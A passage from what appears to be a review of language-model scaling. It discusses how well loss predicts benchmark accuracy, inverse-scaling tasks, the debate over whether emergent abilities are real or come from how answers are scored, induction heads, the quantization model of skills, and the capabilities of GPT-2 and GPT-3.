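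On ARC-Challenge, the correlation between compute and the right answer's log probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Only 40% of questions passed that threshold when the right answer's probability was measured as a share of the total for the listed answers. Converting these shares into scores weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit and can make a seemingly sudden gain look gradual, did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. The correlation weakened in the same order, from log probability down to accuracy, in more than 80% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic tested.

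A model can get better at predicting the right answer and still choose a wrong one. In an invented example, three models of increasing size choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart. Each model also gives some probability to text other than these four choices.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.200 |
| Probability of Sydney | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
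| Probability of Perth and Hobart together | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Loss on the right answer | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Canberra's share of the four | 50% | 33% | 63% |
| Mark | right | wrong | right |

The loss on the right answer, Canberra, falls steadily as the models get larger. But the medium model has learned that an Australian city belongs here, and texts mention Sydney most, so it gives Sydney a higher probability than Canberra. Only the large model has learned enough to rank Canberra first again. A forecast based on the right answer's probability would miss the medium model's drop in accuracy.

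Averaging over many questions does not necessarily remove the problem. Probability that moves from one wrong answer to another changes the mark only if one of them was close in probability to the right answer, so the effects may not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer separately. They found that right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which gives such a forecast some basis. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

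Bhagia and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this idea, replacing the task loss with one that also includes the wrong answers. The change improved the forecasts for ARC-Easy and Social IQa but raised the forecast error on MMLU from about 1% of the score to almost 20%. For now, forecasts are often more accurate when the loss leaves out the wrong answers, even though those answers affect the score.

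These results are consistent with the accurate forecasts at Apple, because Schaeffer and colleagues looked at single questions, while Krajewski and colleagues predicted averages over whole benchmarks. An average can rise smoothly while results on individual questions rise and fall, as long as the balance between gains and losses changes gradually.

### How many tasks follow a regular curve

The least favourable survey is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported regular scaling, and checked whether each task's score followed a simple exponential function of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss decreased, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low before climbing steeply.

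They also showed that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison. Researchers need a common text to compare the losses of models trained on different collections. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on program code, the C4 models seemed much better, because they reached the same HellaSwag scores despite a worse loss. RedPajama contains code and C4 has very little, so the RedPajama models were better at predicting code, but this did not help them with the everyday situations in HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better by one measure of loss and the C4 models by the other.

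Even with the same training data, scores on the same task could follow different trends in two studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which offered more answer choices per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho dropped Social IQa from their analysis because one testing program contained wrong answer labels. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers test the models.

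Several differences explain why this survey's results look so much worse than Apple's. The 39% includes only tasks that fit one particular curve. The survey classed tasks that stayed low and then climbed as irregular because an S-curve described them better, but Krajewski and colleagues' formula and the two-step method both allow for S-shapes. The 39% therefore underestimates the share of tasks that some simple formula can describe, though not necessarily the share that anyone could have forecast. Scores on the flat part of an S-curve give little indication of when the climb will start.

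The choice of tasks also mattered. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks, without BoolQ or CommonsenseQA. The 46 tasks included many less common ones. Task choice is not the whole explanation, because WinoGrande, which Bhagia and colleagues excluded as too noisy, was among the twelve and had an error of only 1.2 points. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted accuracy to compute within a single training recipe, so they did not have to choose a validation text. They excluded scores close to guessing, where forecasts are hardest, and they say that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task.

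So the two results are compatible. A developer who keeps the data and training recipe fixed, and whose small models already do better than guessing, can forecast scores on many benchmarks at slightly larger scales. If no small model can do a task at all, neither method predicts how much compute is needed before scores start to rise.

### One corpus, one curve

The relation between loss and ability seems to change little when the training text stays the same, even if other things change. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints of models trained on several text collections. They measured each checkpoint's loss on general text and its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. The two losses followed a smooth curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, and removing duplicates from a collection moved it slightly.

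Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Transformers with Mamba, a very different design that reads a passage in order and carries a running summary forward. Models of both designs with the same loss on general text had nearly the same loss on the benchmarks. Model size, optimiser settings and the length of text that the model could read at once made little or no difference to this relationship, and the tokenizer made only a small one.

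Their benchmark measure was the loss on right answers, and accuracy does not always improve when that loss falls. The curve was equally smooth for Mamba on ARC-Challenge, where its accuracy never rose above guessing. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues plotted the accuracy of small models trained on the same collection of educational web pages, using a range of multiple-choice tasks that included BoolQ, MMLU and PIQA. Each task had its own curve, some noisy and some not rising steadily, but models with the same loss had similar scores. This held across different model sizes, training lengths and network shapes, and for both normalisation designs they compared.

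If this holds for large models, a better network design would reach a given loss with less compute, but at that loss it would have the same abilities as the old design. Lourie and colleagues draw this conclusion for research on network design, but warn that their method does not work for comparing data. Better data could change which abilities come with a given loss.

There is little evidence for large models, though. Lourie and colleagues assume that the correspondence holds, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues, and illustrate it only with their own small models. On the harder benchmarks, models of that size do little better than guessing, so their scores would be similar whatever their design. The correspondence also doesn't cover post-training.

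There may also be exceptions to the single curve. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite a 2023 result by Liu and colleagues that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on tasks. Those models would be direct counterexamples if they had trained on the same text, but if they had trained on different text, the difference would be expected from Mayilvahanan and colleagues' findings.

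### Better predictors than average loss

Average loss weights every token equally, although few tokens in ordinary text test a model's reasoning. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts all tokens moderately well and the other predicts easy tokens very well and hard ones badly. Hu and colleagues tested whether averaging discards useful information. They trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks, using the model's scores from the first 20% of a training run and its probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. The network's forecasts for the rest of the run were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-curve.

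The S-curve used the model's true later loss, so its errors came entirely from converting loss into accuracy. But only the network had the run's own early scores, which were very informative. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, a version of the network that used early scores but no losses beat one that also used average losses. The version that used individual token probabilities beat both on all ten. Average loss therefore added little to the early scores, while the individual token probabilities helped. The method needs a run that is already under way, so it is less useful for deciding whether to start one.

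Patel and colleagues measured how well models predict expert solutions instead of general text. They give a model a worked solution to a problem and record, for each token, statistics such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model was. They then average these statistics, giving more weight to tokens that are likely to matter, such as rare ones. They reason that a model that can't yet solve a problem may still rate the important steps in an expert's solution as likely. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything.

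Patel and colleagues tried this on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The solutions came from three other AI models. They chose a combination of statistics using four of the benchmarks and checked how well it ranked the models on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The rank correlation with the models' true scores averaged 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

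The low figure for loss means that loss on web text is a poor guide for choosing between finished models from different developers. It does not refute the single curve, because these models came from six families with different training data and had all gone through post-training. The high figure shows that the method ranks models well, but not that it predicts their scores.

In another test, Patel and colleagues ranked 25 text collections by how well a billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. Using small models with 4 to 90 million parameters, they matched the ranking quality of ordinary benchmark tests with about a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also forecast accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. Measures of this kind may therefore detect progress on a task before the score changes, when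 scores provide the least information for fitting Krajewski and colleagues' formula and the S-curve.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, provided early evidence that lower loss could make results worse. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) described 11 datasets of such tasks in *Inverse Scaling* and suggested four causes. Larger models may repeat a memorised text when the prompt asks for a changed version, or imitate undesirable patterns in their training data. They may also solve a similar but easier task instead of the real one, or draw the wrong lesson from examples that are correct but misleading.

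A task called hindsight neglect uses misleading examples. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the examples in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost, but the test question breaks this pattern. For instance, someone might take a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happen to win. The bet loses $89.50 on average, so the right answer is no, but a model that has learned from the examples to look at the outcome will answer yes. A larger model may be more likely to make this mistake because it is better at picking up patterns from examples.

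Many of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that on six of the 11 prize tasks, scores fell at first and then rose as models grew larger. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend on every task U-shaped or flat, and having the models write out intermediate steps turned many of the U-shaped trends into steady improvement. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 reported that the trend on hindsight neglect also reversed with that model. Extending the downward trends to larger models would have given wrong predictions for most of these tasks, and extending an upward trend can also be wrong.

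Researchers still report cases of larger models doing worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems where this happened. Their share ranged from 3.9% of the problems in a set of science and mathematics questions to 11.3% in BoolQ. On these 115 problems, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. Some such problems will appear by chance in any large benchmark, so the percentages are hard to interpret without an estimate of how many to expect by chance. Even if all these reversals are real, larger models did not do worse on about 90% or more of the problems in each benchmark.

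## Do new abilities appear suddenly, and why would they?

Forecasts of task scores fail when none of the small models can do the task. By 2022, researchers had found dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing but a larger one did well. They have argued since then over whether such abilities appear suddenly or develop gradually in ways the tests miss.

### The claim that abilities emerge

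In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They argued that nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the trend from smaller models.

In one of their graphs, GPT-3 models score close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improve sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models improve sharply at 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). Another graph covers Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or its training objective.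 But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, beat guessing at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (540 billion parameters).

The two thresholds for arithmetic differ by a factor of five, so the threshold isn't a fixed property of the task. Wei and colleagues accept this and expect better data or training to lower the threshold. The graphs also have few points. The next smaller PaLM model had roughly a tenth of the compute, so a gradual rise between the two models would look the same as a sudden one.

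### How a test can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and gets a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

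| Accuracy per token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers fully right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the score, while going from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more and adds about 80 points. The weakest model would also usually score zero on a 100-question test, even though it gets one answer in a thousand right.

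Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that errors aren't independent. If errors tend to occur in the same answers, more answers are fully right than the formula predicts. The curve still bends the same way unless the errors nearly always occur together.

They tested the argument on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models grew, scores jumped when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of a model that compresses and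 reconstructs pictures fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the pictures with an error below some cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

They also warn that with some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, researchers can search nearly 90,000 combinations for jumps and may find some by chance.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved among small models whose scores were still near chance. They argued that strict marking of long answers can't fully explain the jumps, because they also occur on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. They claim that some of the reported jumps aren't real, but don't deny that real jumps exist.

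When this explanation is right, a developer can predict the jump by extending the smooth trend in accuracy per token and calculating when the share of fully correct answers will rise. A jump can therefore be sudden but predictable, although Wei and colleagues' definition combines suddenness with unpredictability.

### Thresholds that remain with smoother measures

Some jumps didn't go away when researchers changed the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of size, and models with the same loss had the same scores whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams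 called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

Du and colleagues also scored the two sets of exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models assigned to the right answer showed the same threshold, and so did the Brier score, though less clearly. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the four options and the truth, so a lower score is better. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and one that is confidently wrong scores worse. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores improved but were no better than 0.75, so the models were becoming less confidently wrong but could not yet answer the questions. This weakens the evidence of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who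 had counted a smooth Brier score among LaMDA models as evidence against a jump.

Du and colleagues didn't use continuous measures on the mathematics problems, where a model must write several steps and get the final answer exactly right, so the scoring could still explain the flat part of those curves. On the exams, models might have needed to learn the multiple-choice format first, but scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the two tests differed because the exams are harder.

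They propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Under this definition, a small model can gain an emergent ability by training longer. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, and they caution that larger models may not reach any new thresholds.

Average scores can also stay flat before a threshold while results on easy and hard questions change. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models did on them. As models grew, results on the hardest questions got worse and then improved. Results on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. These trends roughly cancelled out, keeping the average flat until results on the easy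 questions started improving again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns in five BIG-Bench tasks.

One of the hardest questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave it a probability of 18% on average and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the question without the negation, which makes them worse, and only later account for it. For the easy questions they suggest overfitting, but this is doubtful because Du and colleagues note that language models usually underfit their training text.

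Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted into easy and hard. Small models have biases, such as favoring certain answer positions, and a question looks easy if its right answer happens to match the bias. As larger models lose the bias, they do worse on these questions and better on the ones that looked hard. In both examples that Wu and Lo print, the last option got the lowest probability, and it was the right answer only in the hard question.

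Wu and Lo also used the groups to forecast the rise in accuracy. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the threshold, then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. This predicted the rise well on three datasets. But they had located each threshold by eye on the full graph, so they already knew where the rise was when they chose which models to fit. A developer who hasn't yet seen a rise would not know whether one was about to occur.

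### What happens when the same run is repeated

Nearly all of these graphs show one training run for each model size. A run's result depends partly on chance, because the parameters start at random values and the training text comes in a random order. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated small runs hundreds of times in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the text order.

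They trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. The most common result, however, jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%:

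| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Average score | 9% | 27% | 54% | 81% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see scores of zero followed by a jump to 90%. With other random seeds, the jump could come at a smaller or larger size. In a related counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same data and settings, results rose in an almost straight line for some seeds and jumped for others.

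The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so exact-match marking did not cause them. There was also a real minimum size, since models with a single layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were. Some runs succeeded once the models had three layers, well below the size at which most runs did. A graph with one run per size would therefore put the minimum too high.

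Language models showed a similar split. Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset part of the last layer at random and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into a cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. All the copies of a model three times larger scored around or above 25%. Guessing gets 25%, so the copies near zero hadn't learned to give a valid answer. The jump was therefore mostly in following the format, and is little evidence of knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects. The 80 copies' loss on general text formed a single smooth cluster, so it couldn't have been used to tell which copies had failed.

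These models were small or only partly retrained. Repeating a run hundreds of times at GPT-4's scale would cost far too much, so nobody knows how much chance affects the abilities of the largest models.

### Sudden changes during training

Researchers can also follow a single model during training, which avoids comparing different runs. The best-studied sudden change involves attention heads, the components of a Transformer that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that together continue repeated sequences. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in one layer adds to each token information about the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head,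 finds the token that followed the first "cat" and makes "sat" more probable. This method works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and within a short period. The models gained most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better, in the same period. The change made a visible bump in the training loss. When the researchers altered the network so that induction heads could form at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. When they disabled the heads in small models, much of the ability disappeared. They also argue that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models, but they call that evidence circumstantial because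 it consists only of correlations.

Later experiments with simpler tasks support the causal link. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small network to 19 quantities and found that only the three that make up an induction head grew large. Training with just these three gave nearly the same sudden drop in loss.

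A sudden change during training doesn't by itself produce an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense. Every model with at least two layers goes through this change early in training, so models of different sizes all end up with induction heads. Large models will have a skill that small ones lack only if the small ones never learn it or would need longer training to do so.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using Pythia, an openly released family of models with many saved checkpoints. In one task the model had to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing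 of this jump varied between runs, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned the task, while all ten succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters.

To find the cause, the researchers took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This alone gave the earlier model most of the ability. It could already do the rest of the computation but didn't yet attend to the right tokens. In an artificial task where they knew which tokens mattered, pushing attention towards those tokens from the start made learning smooth and almost immediate. The delay therefore came from finding the right attention pattern. The tasks were simple and the models tiny by current standards, so this doesn't show that harder abilities, such as writing a proof, appear in the same way.

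### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

If models learn skills abruptly, it needs explaining why their loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", that it either has or lacks. Some skills help with many more predictions than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Finally, they assume that usefulness follows a power law. The share of predictions that need the k-th skill is

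p_k ∝ k^−(a+1)

where a is a positive constant. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount on each prediction that needs it. After a model has learned n skills, the loss that it could still remove comes from the predictions that need the remaining ones:

remaining loss ∝ p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …

For large n, this sum is close to the integral of k^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a / a. The remaining loss is therefore proportional to n^−a, a power law.

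With a = 1, for example, 5.8% of the removable loss is left after 10 skills and 0.6% after 100. Learning the hundredth skill causes a sudden change on a test of that skill, but it removes only 0.006% of the original removable loss, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, and the remaining loss falls as N^−a. The size term in the Chinchilla formula has the same form. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. Rarer skills need more text to supply those examples, so n grows only as D^(1/(a+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the remaining loss falls as D^−(a/(a+1)).

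Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data built to fit it. A network received 100 bits and had to classify the number of ones among three of them as odd or even. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three bits, and their frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each version suddenly, mostly the common ones first, but the average loss fell roughly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure.

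The evidence from language is mixed. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular size. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which the researchers explain by saying that those predictions need several skills. That explanation is hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to any smooth curve. There was also only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be chance. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them. One group, for instance, contained tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. Under the theory, group sizes should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would also fit quite different ones.

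The theory is less accurate for data. It predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with model size. The corrected Chinchilla formula has a model-size exponent of 0.348, which by the theory implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, which predicts that the two exponents are equal and is closer to published results.

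The order of learning is also less fixed than the theory assumes. In Baherwani and colleagues' runs, models of the same size learned the same skill at very different times, so usefulness can determine the order only on average. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) revises the theory in another way, so that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. This version still predicts a smooth loss curve but no longer implies that single skills appear suddenly.

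Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This would be useful because it wouldn't require a model that can already do the task, but they didn't try it.

### Tasks that need several skills

A task may need several skills, and a model that lacks one of them fails. In the quantization model, a task that needs the 10th, 50th and 400th skills becomes possible only when the network learns the 400th, long after it learned the other two. Gradual improvement in skills can have a similar effect. If a task needs five independent skills and the model applies each correctly 70% of the time, it succeeds in 17% of attempts. At 90% it succeeds in 59%. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-token answer, but here partial credit doesn't give the user a solution.

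Wei and colleagues mention a related reason for a threshold, which is that a task with many interdependent steps may need a network with at least a corresponding number of layers. Zhao and colleagues' single-layer models fit this idea. A model can partly get around the limit by writing out its intermediate steps, because each new token gives it another pass through the network.

Yet combinations of skills needn't lag far behind single skills. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. They also assume that the scaling laws hold and that mistakes on these questions follow the reducible part of the loss, which roughly halves when model size and data both grow tenfold. Under these assumptions, they prove that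 competence in combinations of skills improves almost as fast as in single skills. This is because ordinary text already mixes skills, so a model that fails at most combinations can't predict it well.

The result also suggests that models do more than repeat their training text. Ten thousand skills can form about 4 × 10¹⁴ different sets of four, roughly 300 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text. A model that is competent in even a tenth of these sets must be able to handle most of that tenth without having been trained on an example.

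These two accounts make different predictions, but about different kinds of task. Arora and Goyal count a model as competent if it answers questions about texts that involve several skills. Their theorem has little bearing on long calculations in which one mistake spoils the result, and performance on those is still likely to rise late. The theorem also doesn't predict a sudden jump. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale.

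Their theory rests on assumptions that are hard to check, especially that texts combine skills at random. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues directly tested whether language models can combine several skills in new ways. But they tested fully trained models. Checking what the theory says about how fast single skills and combinations improve together would require the same tests on models of many sizes.

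### Which kinds of suddenness are real

The best evidence for real jumps comes from single training runs, where the probability of a right answer can rise steeply and researchers have identified internal changes that cause the rise. Jumps between models of different sizes are harder to interpret. Some come from strict marking, and others from chance differences in whether a training run succeeds. In the second case, each model either has the skill or lacks it, but the chance of acquiring it grows smoothly with scale. A developer could forecast the odds that a larger run will succeed, but not the outcome. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the rest reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

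*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence should be tested by changing the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions, and by examining the mechanism. Few of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have been tested in all these ways. Du and colleagues' thresholds persisted on the exams under a different metric, but the mechanism remains unknown.

A jump that comes from how answers are scored can still matter a great deal to users, because many answers are of little use unless they are entirely right. Suppose a program is 100 tokens long and any wrong token breaks it. If errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of tokens right writes a working program 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90%. The model improves gradually, but for the user it goes from almost never working to usually working. Developers could have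 anticipated this by counting wrong tokens, while users can judge when the tool is worth using from the share of programs that work. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgements of quality also have such thresholds.

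## Which abilities appeared as models grew, and which were foreseen?

An ability can develop gradually and still surprise everyone if nobody thought to test for it. OpenAI's GPT series is a well-documented record of which abilities appeared between 2019 and 2023 and which ones its developers had expected. Because the training recipe changed between generations, comparing models of different sizes within a generation shows the effect of scale more clearly than comparing generations.

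### GPT-2 and tasks without task training

Before GPT-2, developers usually pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it on thousands of labelled examples of each task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested how much a model could do without fine-tuning. They trained four models, the largest being GPT-2, and presented each task as text to continue. To get a summary, for instance, they gave the model an article followed by "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read".

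| Accuracy | 117M parameters | 345M | 762M | 1.5B (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 46.0% | 55.5% | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| Missing noun in a children's book | 87.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| Missing name in a children's book | 83.4% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 89.1% |

These tests are close to the training objective. On others, GPT-2 showed some ability, but too little to be useful. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest model. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right, or 17 by a more generous count. GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, but they got much worse without the "TL;DR:" hint, so the model was responding to it. Its best result was on questions about a passage, where it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained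 on more than 127,000 examples.

The four models differed from earlier ones in more than size. Radford and colleagues trained them on 8 million web pages linked in upvoted posts on the forum Reddit, whereas most earlier models learned from a single kind of text, such as news or novels. They also doubled the length of text the models could read at once. All four shared these changes, so size explains the differences between them, but nobody tested how much the new text contributed.

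Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn the tasks people demonstrate in text, because doing so helps it predict the text. For example, a web page may quote a French phrase and then give the English. They published this idea with their results rather than registering it beforehand, and they could not use it to estimate how well the model would do. They called GPT-2's French-to-English translation surprising, because they had removed non-English pages from the training text. About 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier systems trained without translated pairs had used. GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best of those earlier systems scored 33.5.

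### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Radford and colleagues had put a few solved examples in the prompt for translation and factual questions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made this method the main subject of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. The model's parameters don't change during testing, so it has to infer the task from the prompt alone.

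| Accuracy | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, no examples | 42.7% | 63.6% | 72.5% | 76.2% |
| LAMBADA, many examples | 22.0% | 57.0% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA, no examples | 4.2% | 19.7% | 41.8% | 64.3% |
| TriviaQA, many examples | 7.0% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

On LAMBADA, examples in the prompt made the small models worse and the large ones better. Using examples was therefore a separate ability that grew with model size.

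Arithmetic improved much more abruptly. With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and all harder problems right less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and 94% on three-digit subtraction. Its score fell to about 25% with four digits and 10% with five. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found 17. They found 2 when they searched for subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

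"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on newly invented word puzzles that were unlikely to occur in the training text. In one, the model had to remove symbols inserted between the letters of a word. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples in the prompt, 45% with one and 67% with many. Scores on most of the puzzles rose fairly smoothly with model size, but no model could reverse the letters of a word.

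Brown and colleagues describe their method for GPT-3 as a fairly direct enlargement of GPT-2's, with more varied text, longer training and another doubling of the length of text the model could process at once. Scale explains more in GPT-3's case than in the other two discussed here.

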